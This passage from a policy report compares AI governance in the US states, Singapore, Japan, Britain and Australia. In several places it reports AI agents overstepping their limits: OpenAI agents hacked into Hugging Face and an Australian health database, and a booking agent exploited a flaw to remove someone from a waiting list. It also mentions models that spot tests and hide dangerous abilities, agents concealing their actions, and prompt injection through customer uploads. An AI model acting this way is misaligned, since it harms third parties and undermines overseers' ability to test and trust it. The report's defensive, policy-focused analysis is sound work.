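State legislatures have gone further by giving legal protection to companies that follow NIST's guidance. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits intentionally using AI for certain purposes, such as discriminating unlawfully or encouraging people to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The act is much narrower than the original bill, which would have placed broad duties on companies that make or use high-risk AI.

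Colorado's 2024 AI Act was closer to that first Texas bill. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, including hiring. The supermarket chain would have needed a risk management programme, with the NIST framework as one of the models. A company that found and corrected a violation could also defend itself by showing that it followed the framework. Legislators postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026 to give themselves time to revise it, so a company should check the current law before relying on the defence in the 2024 text.

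*NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* lists Virginia as a third state with such a provision, but Virginia's governor vetoed the bill in March 2025. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Both the Texas act and Colorado's 2024 text refer to the *latest* version of NIST's documents. This keeps state law up to date without a new vote, but it also lets federal officials change what counts as good practice in a state. If NIST deleted the measure on fairness and bias, a company might be able to claim Colorado's defence in a discrimination case without having tested for bias. A legislature could prevent this by naming the 2023 version, though its law would then gradually become outdated.

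#### Government contracts

Government contracts can make the framework binding on suppliers without a new law. If a city's contract for a benefits chatbot requires the supplier to test and monitor it as NIST recommends, a supplier that doesn't is in breach, and the city can withhold payment or end the agreement. Other customers also benefit if the supplier sells them the same tested product.

In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and keep monitoring it, which is close to what NIST recommends under Measure and Manage. The government can also use its buying power for other aims. A July 2025 order limited agencies to buying language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". Procurement rules therefore depend on the priorities of whoever is in office, and they do not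 affect companies that do not seek government customers.

### Process without limits

The main criticism of the NIST framework is that it offers organisations a way to think about risk but prohibits nothing. Two companies could follow it equally carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same product. Knowing that a company uses the framework therefore gives an outsider some information about its documentation but very little about how safe its systems are.

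NIST acknowledged in 2023 that using the framework would not by itself give organisations the right incentives, and that it still had to develop ways to measure whether the framework makes AI more trustworthy. It also warned that companies can oversimplify or game the measurements the framework depends on.

Defenders reply that people use the framework because it is flexible. A small firm can start with a few of the 72 items, and a bank can fit them into its existing risk management. To set fixed limits, NIST would have had to settle hundreds of arguments about particular uses, and it lacks both the expertise and the authority to decide most of them. State legislatures might also have found a framework with limits harder to adopt, since they would have had to accept NIST's judgement about each limit. Texas and Colorado set the legal duty themselves and used NIST's framework for the method,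 which is probably the best use of such a document.

The reply is convincing where another law sets the limit, as discrimination law does for the hiring tool. It is much weaker for the most capable models, because no federal statute sets a limit on how much help they may give with a weapon or a cyberattack. Their developers set their own risk tolerance, and most of the people a mistake would harm are neither their customers nor their shareholders.

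## Singapore's model frameworks

Singapore publishes voluntary "model frameworks" and has added to them as new types of AI came into use. It issued the general Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and a second edition in 2020, then a framework for generative AI in 2024 and one for AI agents on 22 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which developed the framework for agents, regulates telecoms and media companies and promotes the digital economy. Singapore has no law specifically about AI, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

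The 2019 framework turned general principles into practices for companies, such as deciding how closely a person should supervise an automated decision. The second edition added examples from companies that had tried those practices. The 2024 framework also covered problems that begin when a developer trains a model, such as the use of personal data and copyrighted material. Tech Jacks Solutions' *GenAI & Agentic AI Frameworks* reports that the 2024 framework covers nine subjects and that more than 50 organisations contributed to it.

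The 2026 framework covers AI that acts for its users. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos, a month before CAISI began work on agent standards in the United States. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by her ministry, MDDI, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies.

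The current version, 1.5, dates from 20 May 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), it adds case studies and advice on groups of agents, agents bought from other companies, and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before). A lawyer at Rajah & Tann, a Singapore firm that advises companies on technology law, wrote some of the additions, according to the firm's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*.

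### What can go wrong when AI acts

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It separates an agent's "action-space", which is what it may do, from its autonomy, which is its freedom to decide when and how to do it. A research agent that plans its own work but can only read web pages has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. An agent that pays invoices from a fixed checklist has little autonomy, but its mistakes are more expensive.

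IMDA names five kinds of harmful outcome:

- **Erroneous actions.** An agent books a medical appointment for the wrong date.
- **Unauthorised actions.** It goes ahead without the human approval that company policy requires.
- **Biased or unfair actions.** It favours some suppliers, or some job applicants, over others.
- **Data breaches.** It reveals customers' details, because an attacker tricked it or because it did not recognise them as sensitive.
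- **Disruption to connected systems.** It deletes a company's code or overwhelms another system with requests.

IMDA acknowledges that most of the flaws behind these outcomes are familiar from chatbots. Connecting several agents adds some new problems. In one of IMDA's examples, an agent hallucinates an inventory figure, and the agents that receive it order far too much or too little.

An organisation should assess these risks before it deploys an agent. Complicated tasks, freedom to improvise and contact with outside systems make failure more likely. The harm depends on what the agent can read, what it can change, and whether anyone can reverse the change.

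The January text treats all this mainly as a matter of malfunctions and attacks. For instance, it recommends that companies log an agent's plan and reasoning so that a user can check them. This would reveal many honest mistakes, but it is weaker protection against an agent that conceals what it is doing. TC260 described such concealment in its 2026 framework, which has an appendix on agents. IMDA published its text six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the omission is understandable.

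### A refund agent

IMDA groups its advice into four dimensions: limiting the risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. An online furniture shop shows how they work together. Its agent talks to customers, changes their records and issues refunds. The amounts below are illustrative, because IMDA doesn't set any.

#### Permissions

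The shop first decides which tools and data the agent needs for its job. IMDA recommends giving an agent only those, a principle called "least privilege".

| Task | What the agent may do | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Read the records of the customer in the conversation | None |
| Correct a delivery address | Change that field only, with the old address kept | Only if the change is unusual |
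| Refund up to S$50 | Pay the original card, once per order | None in advance; staff check a sample |
| Refund more than S$50 | Prepare the refund but not pay it | An employee approves each one |
| Delete an account | Nothing; the agent has no tool for this | An employee does it |

The shop should enforce these limits in the database and the payment system as well as in the agent's instructions, because a customer's message or photo of a broken chair could contain a prompt injection. If the payment system rejects any unapproved refund above S$50, the injection gains the customer very little. IMDA also suggests "taint tracing", in which the shop maps where untrusted material such as the photo can travel and what it could influence.

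The agent needs its own identity, linked to a person or department, so that the logs show who is responsible for a change. Employees should generally not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, an employee who may approve refunds of up to S$200 could not authorise the agent to refund S$500.

IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems assume a single user and work poorly for an agent that acts for many people with different permissions, such as a customer-service agent.

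#### Approvals

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. A customer who changes an address and then asks for an expensive replacement might be a thief using someone else's account, so an AI agent should pass that request to an employee.

The framework is less clear about small refunds. It lists payments among the irreversible actions that can require approval, which suggests that a person should check even a S$5 refund. But it also describes an arrangement where people approve only payments above a set amount. The second approach is more practical, and IMDA accepts that constant human oversight becomes impractical at scale. Still, the shop has to choose the amount without guidance on an upper limit.

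Approval only helps if the employee pays attention. IMDA recommends using short, clear requests instead of long logs, training employees to recognize common failures, and auditing approvals regularly. If an employee has approved 300 refunds in a row, the approval records alone will not show whether the agent was right every time or the employee stopped reading. The shop could check by occasionally inserting a request it knows to be wrong.

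#### Tests and monitoring

Before the launch, IMDA would have the shop test four things:

1. **Task execution.** Does the customer get the right amount?
2. **Policy compliance.** Does the agent ask for approval at S$51?
3. **Use of tools.** Does it check the order before it pays, and enter the right card?
4. **Robustness.** If the payment system stops responding halfway through, does the agent try again and pay twice?

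The shop should test the agent in a realistic copy of its systems, with no real money, and check each step as well as the result. It should also run the tests many times, because an agent can respond differently to the same request. If the agent pays the wrong amount once in every 1,000 requests, 100 tests would have only about a one-in-ten chance of revealing the error. At 20,000 requests a month, the agent would make about 20 wrong payments.

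IMDA therefore advises a gradual launch. The shop might first let experienced staff use the agent, then a small share of customers. Automatic alerts can catch patterns that no single approval would, such as thirty S$49 refunds to one card in an afternoon. A serious alert should pause the agent until a person has looked into it.

#### Customers, staff and suppliers

The shop should tell customers that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data and whom to contact if it makes a mistake. Employees need training to supervise the agent. IMDA also warns that staff may lose basic skills when agents take over entry-level work, so the shop will need people who can still settle disputes when the agent is offline.

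If the shop buys the agent from another company, the shop remains accountable for what the agent does. IMDA recommends contract terms on security, performance and data protection, and product features such as detailed logs. If the supplier can't provide these, the shop should look for another product or give the agent less access. Limiting access is more realistic for a small business, which has little power to negotiate with a large software company.

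Some risk remains after all these precautions, and IMDA, like NIST, leaves each organisation to decide whether that risk is tolerable. But IMDA's advice is more specific than NIST's general framework, and a shop owner could turn most of it into settings, tests and staff instructions.

### AI Verify and the testing kits

IMDA also gives companies tools to check whether their systems behave as intended. The oldest is AI Verify, a software toolkit that tests AI against principles from the OECD, the EU and national governments. A company runs it on its own system and receives a standard report, which it can share with customers and regulators, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *AI testing and governance framework*.

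A bank choosing between two credit-scoring products could ask both suppliers for this report and compare the results. But each supplier tests its own product and decides who sees the report, so the bank may never learn about a bad result.

AI Verify was designed for systems that classify things or make predictions. A second tool, Project Moonshot, tests language models. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Verify Testing Ecosystem*, Moonshot includes more than 100 sets of benchmark questions, along with automated attacks that try to make a model leak data or ignore its safeguards.

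A model that passes these tests can still fail inside a particular product. In February 2025, IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began a pilot that paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations using generative AI in ten industries, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *Singapore Unveils Insights from world's first technical testing of real world applications*. IMDA followed the pilot in January 2026 with its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which covers five risks and discusses how to decide what score is good enough, but leaves agents to future work.

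### Three additions in October 2026

On 14 October 2026, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced a starter kit for agents, an accreditation scheme for testing firms and a cybersecurity taskforce.

The new kit has four steps, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026): identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Testers look at everything the agent did during a task. In one of Ng's examples, an agent asked to book a gym class for someone in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user had got closer to a place might have counted this as a success.

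*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. Their experience should make the toolkit practical. The consultation also gives companies that sell agents some influence over what counts as a reasonable test.

The AI Tester Accreditation Programme helps businesses find competent outside testers. The AI Verify Foundation examines a firm's technical skill, track record and finances before accrediting it for a year. It began with five firms: PwC Singapore, Vulcan, Resaro, Knovel Engineering and AIDX Tech. Each is accredited only for particular kinds of testing, so a business still has to check that a firm is accredited for the testing its system needs.

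Outside testing partly addresses the weakness in AI Verify, because companies no longer have to assess themselves. However, the scheme does not require companies to hire a tester, and those with the most to hide may be the least likely to do so.

The third initiative, the Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce (Fairs), focuses on attacks that use AI, whereas the other two help a company examine its own agent. Its more than 20 members, from telecoms, media, cybersecurity and AI, will work on defending their industries against these attacks. They expect to publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027.

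### Influence beyond Singapore

In 2024 ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, published a voluntary Guide on AI Governance and Ethics that closely follows Singapore's general framework and uses the same four headings. Singapore also leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance, according to MDDI. A shared guide helps companies that operate in several of these countries, though each government still makes its own laws.

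Singapore has also brought together researchers from countries that compete in AI, hosting meetings on safety research in April 2025 and May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the results of the second meeting and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The steering committee includes Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI security, Andrew Yao of CnAISDA, and Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. Contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei also took part. All contributors participated as individuals, so the document does not commit their employers or governments.

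The first edition divided research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. The second adds societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse that are not prevented. It also gives more attention to models that recognise a test and hide dangerous abilities, a problem that the agentic framework's advice on logging and testing does not solve.

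A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. Several, including least privilege, traceable identity and human oversight, match IMDA's advice. The evidence for the principles varies, and researchers are still studying how to keep groups of agents stable.

The Consensus is "not a policy document", but one of its conclusions bears directly on policy. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and argue that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them and face more accountability. This is awkward for Singapore, which has put much of its effort into explaining good methods to companies that can choose whether to adopt them.

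### Existing law and stronger safeguards

Companies in Singapore remain legally accountable for their AI agents whether or not they follow the framework, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. In October 2025, MDDI (2025) named the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act among the laws that already cover many AI risks.

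A year later, on 7 October 2026, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, made the same argument to Singapore's Parliament after an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database. He said that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents, and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review* (Tan, 2026) reports that the hack was the first known case of AI hacking a government network.

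The government may be moving towards more binding rules. On 6 October, Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). On 4 November, another minister, Jasmin Lau, told Parliament that officials were working with industry, regulators and other countries on safeguards and standards for agents (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

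Members of Parliament had been asking for months when the voluntary approach would end. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger a move to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and that it would keep monitoring how agents were used, but named no trigger. In July, Alex Yeo quoted the updated national AI strategy, under which the government will "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", and asked what the threshold for doing so was. When Cai Yinzhou asked about mandatory requirements in August, MDDI (2026) referred to its July answer.

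MDDI has since restated the factors it gave in July: how people deploy the technology, what harm it could do, and how well existing measures work. These are sensible, but a company could not use them to predict when a rule was coming. The last is also hard to judge under a voluntary system, because companies that ignore the framework do not have to tell anyone.

Teo is fairly critical of the companies. In CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026), the minister's main example is that malicious users can get round content filters and identity checks by switching to openly available models. Compulsory rules for companies that deploy agents would do little about those users, but they would do more where a regulator can identify the operator and the possible harm is large, as with an agent that helps to run a hospital or a power station. Singapore's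 regulators already work with critical infrastructure operators to decide which safeguards those operators need, and some of these safeguards are compulsory.

In September, Teo suggested that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Airlines have to meet safety standards, so a similar regime for AI would have to be at least partly compulsory. The October schemes could provide part of it. For example, a regulator could require a hospital to have its agent tested by an accredited firm before using it, while the furniture shop continued to follow IMDA's advice voluntarily. Singapore has five accredited firms, which might not yet be enough to test even the hospitals' agents.

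## Japan's guidelines and its law without penalties

Japan, unlike Singapore, has passed a law specifically about AI, the AI Promotion Act of 2025. But the act is mostly about developing and using the technology, and it contains no fines or criminal penalties for companies. Detailed safety advice is in the AI Guidelines for Business, a non-binding document first published in April 2024 by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

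### One document in place of three

Before 2024, a Japanese company had to consult three sets of guidelines. MIC had written one for AI research and development and another for AI use, and METI a third on putting AI principles into practice. The ministries merged them after seeking the views of about 100 experts. The current edition, MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), came out on 31 March 2026.

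MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) divides the guidelines' ten principles into two groups. Each business should follow seven itself: human-centric AI, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. It should pursue the other three (education, fair competition and innovation) together with the rest of society. The first seven are close to NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI, but the human-centric principle adds that companies should not build or use AI to manipulate people's decisions or emotions.

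MIC and METI define AI governance as keeping risks at a level acceptable to "stakeholders", including outsiders whom the AI might affect. NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, so the Japanese definition is stricter on paper. But the ministries don't specify that level, so a company whose customers, staff and neighbours disagree about a risk still has to decide for itself what is acceptable.

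### Developers, providers and business users

The guidelines give separate advice to developers, who build AI models and systems; providers, who turn them into products or services; and business users, who use AI in their work. They do not cover data suppliers or people who use AI privately. A company that buys data to train a model is therefore responsible for that data.

Suppose one firm develops a model that predicts whether tenants will pay their rent. A second firm builds the model into software, and a letting agency uses the software to assess applicants.

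The developer should train the model on representative data, test it for unfair bias and keep records that would help explain a failure. It should also tell the software firm what the model is suitable for and warn that its accuracy may change once people start using it.

The software firm should stay within those limits and check how its customers' circumstances differ from what the developer expected. If the developer used data from Tokyo, for example, the predictions might be poor in a small town. The firm should also monitor the results for bias and ask the developer to re-examine the model if necessary.

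The agency should enter accurate data, tell applicants that it is using AI and have a person make the final judgement. That person should take automation bias into account. The agency should also explain a rejection if the applicant asks. MIC and METI do not address the applicants, but this advice would probably help them more than anything else in the document.

One firm can have several roles. According to the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026), the latest edition makes clear that a provider that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular use) is also a developer. A provider that only puts examples in its instructions to the model has not trained it. This helps firms tell which recommendations apply to them.

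### Extra expectations for advanced AI

For developers of the most advanced systems, MIC and METI reproduce the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process and encourage them to consult it. Under the code, developers should test a system at several points, particularly before release, and use outside testers as well as their own. The tests should cover:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
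- cyberattacks
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or industry

Developers should also publish the test results for major new releases, protect their models' weights from theft and share information about attempts to get round safeguards.

The code dates from October 2023, almost a year before TC260's first framework, which named self-copying as a danger but did not recommend testing for it. However, the code does not specify which test results should prevent a release. MIC and METI also define advanced systems only as "the most advanced", with no threshold for computation or capability, so a developer near the boundary can decide that the code does not apply to it.

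Extreme risks are less prominent in the rest of the guidelines. MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) lists 21 examples of risks, from hallucination to unemployment, and none is about AI escaping human control. The ministries do recommend that people be able to control AI when necessary. They also mention the loss of control of a robot, but they treat it as a fault that guardrails should minimise.

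### Three revisions and the arrival of agents

The ministries call the guidelines a "living document". They made a small update in November 2024, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.01版）* (2024), and a larger one in March 2025, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）* (2025). The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) explained that the 2025 edition put more emphasis on training staff to understand AI's limits and on human involvement in decisions.

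Officials collected comments for the third revision of the guidelines in October 2025 and discussed them that December. The secretariat of the government's AI governance panel listed agents, robots and the description of risks among the subjects to update. It also listed the difficulties businesses had in using the guidelines.

The March 2026 edition defines an AI agent as a system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". A footnote adds that a limited degree of autonomy is enough. The edition also covers "physical AI", such as self-driving vehicles and mobile robots. Oh-Ebashi summarises the risks for both: unintended actions, more ways for attackers to get in, systems so complex that people struggle to control them, and malicious code. MIC and METI recommend building in human judgement and giving a system only the permissions it needs. They also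 advise companies to consider what data remains in the hardware, which matters when someone sells or scraps a robot that has been used in people's homes.

This is sound advice, but much thinner than Singapore's framework for agents, which IMDA had published two months earlier.

The new edition also has more on risk grading. A company should assess each of its uses of AI, sort them into levels such as high, medium and low, and plan its precautions accordingly. To help with this, MIC and METI's voluntary guidelines refer companies to the list of high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act, which is legally binding in the EU.

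For companies that struggle with the text, the ministries have drafted a handbook and released a chatbot that answers questions about the guidelines. The handbook is for organisations that are just starting to manage AI risks. It had no English version when Oh-Ebashi described it in summer 2026, and the guidelines' checklist and worksheet are also only in Japanese.

### The AI Promotion Act

In early 2024 Japan's government seemed to favour strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The law that parliament approved on 28 May 2025 is much milder. The Cabinet Office justified it by saying that Japan was lagging behind in developing and using AI and that many citizens were concerned about the technology. Most of the Act's 28 articles are about the lag in development and use.

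The AI Promotion Act (2025, English text from Japanese Law Translation) sets up an AI Strategic Headquarters in the cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, and all the other ministers are members. The headquarters drafts a national AI plan and coordinates the ministries' work. The Act also requires the government to support research, widen access to computing facilities and datasets, train specialists, and issue guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI.

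Under Article 7, companies that develop or use AI should try to use it actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take. The Act does not explain what cooperation involves. It does not mention foreign companies either, but according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, discussions in parliament indicated that they should expect the Act to apply to them too.

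#### What officials can do about a harmful system

Article 16, the most important for safety, requires the government to analyse cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights, and to consider how to respond. The government then gives companies guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures".

If the letting software gave foreign residents low scores regardless of income, officials could study the case, ask the software firm for its test results and advise it to correct the model. The firm would have a duty to cooperate, but if it refused, officials could not use the Act to fine it, order it to change the software or take the product off the market. They would need another law, such as the one on personal information if the firm had misused applicants' data.

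Prabhakar and colleagues describe the Act as relying on guidance, information requests and public disclosure. Disclosure could be the most effective of the three against a firm with a well-known brand, but it has the weakest basis in the Act's text. No article expressly allows the government to name a company that ignores its advice, so officials would probably have to argue that naming it was one of the "other necessary measures".

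### The national plan and the guideline under the Act

The headquarters approved a draft plan and a guideline on 19 December 2025, in a meeting that lasted ten minutes according to the official record. The ministers changed nothing, so officials and expert advisers had evidently settled the content beforehand.

The cabinet adopted the plan four days later. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Its measures come under four headings: faster use of AI, stronger development, leadership in AI governance, and continuing change towards an AI society. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025), the government warned that Japan trails even some smaller economies in AI development and that the gap is growing every year.

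The plan's main slogan, "trustworthy AI", has a commercial purpose as well as a protective one. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) note that few people in Japan use AI in daily life or at work, and public concern about the technology may be part of the reason. If so, making AI safer could also increase its use. Internal affairs minister Hayashi told the December meeting that Japan needed trustworthy AI of its own to avoid depending too much on foreign models. Hayashi listed research on evaluating AI and on countering false information among the ministry's contributions to the plan. A draft of a later plan keeps the same four headings and has a subtitle about making Japan stronger and more prosperous.

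The government issued the December 2025 guideline under Article 13 of the Act. It covers everyone involved with AI, including researchers. It is separate from the AI Guidelines for Business, which are more detailed but have no basis in statute. Both ask for voluntary efforts, and a company faces no penalty under the Act for ignoring either.

### Japan's AI Safety Institute

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, three months after Britain announced its own. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and several ministries support it. The institute studies how to test AI, helps prepare standards and exchanges information with its foreign counterparts. It has published a guide to evaluating AI safety, last updated in March 2025, and released a testing tool.

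The institute has also compared the AI Guidelines for Business with the NIST framework, item by item. A company that sells in both countries can use the comparison to see which of its precautions already meet the other country's recommendations.

The AI Promotion Act does not mention the institute, and no article allows officials to require a developer to submit a model for testing. A developer that declined to let the institute examine a new model could still release the model in Japan.

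### The arguments over a law without penalties

In the preface to the guidelines, MIC and METI defend voluntary guidance with the familiar argument that legislation cannot keep up with AI. They add that detailed obligations might hold back innovation that Japan needs as its population ages and its workforce shrinks. They prefer to set goals and let companies decide how to meet them.

Japan's record supports the argument that guidelines can be updated quickly. The ministries revised theirs three times in two years, and added AI agents, without going through parliament. Speed is a weaker argument for having no penalties, because a short law could require companies to answer officials' questions, fine those that refuse, and still leave all the technical detail to guidance.

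The design also assumes that companies will cooperate. MIC and METI warn them that they could lose business if the public thinks their precautions are inadequate. Some appear willing. Ten companies, including Fujitsu, Panasonic and IBM, let the ministries describe how they manage AI, and by March 2026, nine of the 25 organisations that had reported on how they follow the Hiroshima code were Japanese. But these companies all volunteered, so they are weak evidence of how other companies will behave.

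The main objection, which Prabhakar and colleagues raise about voluntary guidance in general, is that an organisation can ignore it without penalty. A handbook and a chatbot help a company that wants to follow the guidelines and doesn't know how, but they make no difference to one that has decided the advice costs too much to follow. Public pressure may also work less well on a foreign developer with few customers in Japan, or on a firm that most tenants won't have heard of, like the one behind the letting software.

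The Act requires the government to review how the law is working, taking account of international trends, and to act on the results if necessary, but it sets no deadline. Repeated refusals to follow official advice would be a good reason to add penalties. But the government does not have to publish its advice or companies' responses, so parliament and the public might not find out about any refusals.

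## Guidance in place of planned laws in Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia both told companies to expect binding AI rules. Britain's Labour government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but has not introduced a bill. Australia proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI the same year and dropped them in December 2025. Each country instead relies on voluntary guidance, existing regulators, and a public institute that can study advanced models but cannot stop a company from releasing one.

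### Britain's white paper

In March 2023, Britain's Conservative government published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which set out five principles for regulators to apply in their own fields using their existing powers. The government did not create an AI regulator or propose a new statute. Ministers expected to later give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles, but first wanted to see how the system worked without one.

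For example, a mortgage lender might use AI to decide who gets a loan. The Financial Conduct Authority can check whether the lender treats customers fairly and which manager is responsible. The Information Commissioner's Office covers the use of applicants' personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission covers discrimination. The principles give the three regulators a common list of things to look for, but no new powers. The system works less well when an employer uses similar software to sort job applications. Data protection and equality law still apply, but no regulator specialises in recruitment.

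Parliament's early response was fairly favourable. In May 2024 a Commons committee said the sector-by-sector approach was right, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. But the committee also wanted the government to check whether regulators had the powers they needed, and warned that regulators' responsibilities might overlap, the law firm Wiggin notes. A House of Lords report on language models had called for some regulators to be given powers to investigate and impose sanctions (techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*).

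The Conservative government also explained when it would consider binding rules. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes its conditions, which included inadequate existing safeguards, ministers' doubts that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and existing legal powers that could not deal with the risk. These conditions are more useful than Singapore's general factors because someone could check them against events. Both are weakened, however, because companies do not have to report their failures.

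### The AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit, to test the most advanced models. At the summit, developers agreed to let governments examine models before release. By May 2024, the institute still lacked access to some models, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, and MPs wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused access.

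In February 2025, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also studies loss of control over AI systems.

Access has improved since 2024. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs in July 2026 that the institute had evaluated all the main recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Narayan's evidence, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), is the government's fullest defence of seeking access without a law. Narayan argued that no country outside the United States had used legal powers to obtain models before release, and that only Britain had obtained the leading closed models at all. Narayan said companies cooperate because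 the institute's staff are good at testing, and did not rule out a law but wanted evidence that it would work better.

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, replied that the tests were incomplete. The institute could not verify how well the safeguards in the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and it had time to produce only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered to share more detail. Both could be right, since a test can be thorough in some areas and still finish too early to cover the version customers receive.

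Narayan's argument about access is reasonable. A company that has to hand over a model might do only the legal minimum, while a willing one may send engineers to help. But a law could set a minimum testing period and leave the rest to cooperation. Good access also doesn't determine what happens after a bad result. Maynard said that Britain could not stop a model's release, and Narayan agreed, adding that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either.

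### The promised bill

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's legislative plans, mentioned the idea but did not name a bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would come within a year. It would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the AI Safety Institute more independence. By June 2025 ministers had postponed the bill by at least another year and were considering a broader one that would also cover copyright. *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* (Heaton, 2026) notes that no bill had appeared by September 2026.

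In a Lords debate in June 2026, one speaker attributed the government's hesitation over AI legislation to a fear of holding back growth and to the example of Europe, where the speaker thought regulation had damaged innovation. The speaker contrasted this with cybersecurity, where the government was willing to legislate across the economy (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

#### Two committees, two kinds of law

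Pressure for a bill grew in the autumn. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee had heard about sexualised deepfakes, profiling that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic prisoners, and software that flagged workers for discipline without good reason. It found the existing law "patchy and confused", with no body to coordinate the regulators. It also found that large developers could pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to find and fix faults.

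The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator, stricter duties for riskier uses and a ban on the most dangerous ones. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers and a ban on software that infers people's emotions.

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, starts with the most capable models and lists ten gaps in the British system. Nobody has defined which risks are acceptable. The government has no statutory right to examine a model, no power to halt its deployment and no system of compulsory incident reporting. There are too few controls on what developers do with models internally, and whistleblowers have too little protection. The committee recommends several kinds of law, including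 a duty on developers to prevent harm.

One of these laws would mainly help people whom an AI system had treated unfairly, while the other would help officials deal with a model that should not have been released. A bill that did both would range from prisoner profiling to the security of test environments, and ministers had already lost time in 2025 by broadening their plans. A short bill on access and incident reporting would be easier to pass, but it would disappoint the human rights committee.

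In a letter on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November. When it had not appeared, campaigners wrote to the prime minister that the government's approach might be systematically overlooking human rights, in *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published by the Open Rights Group. In its reply on 20 November, the government emphasised the continuing role of specialist regulators.

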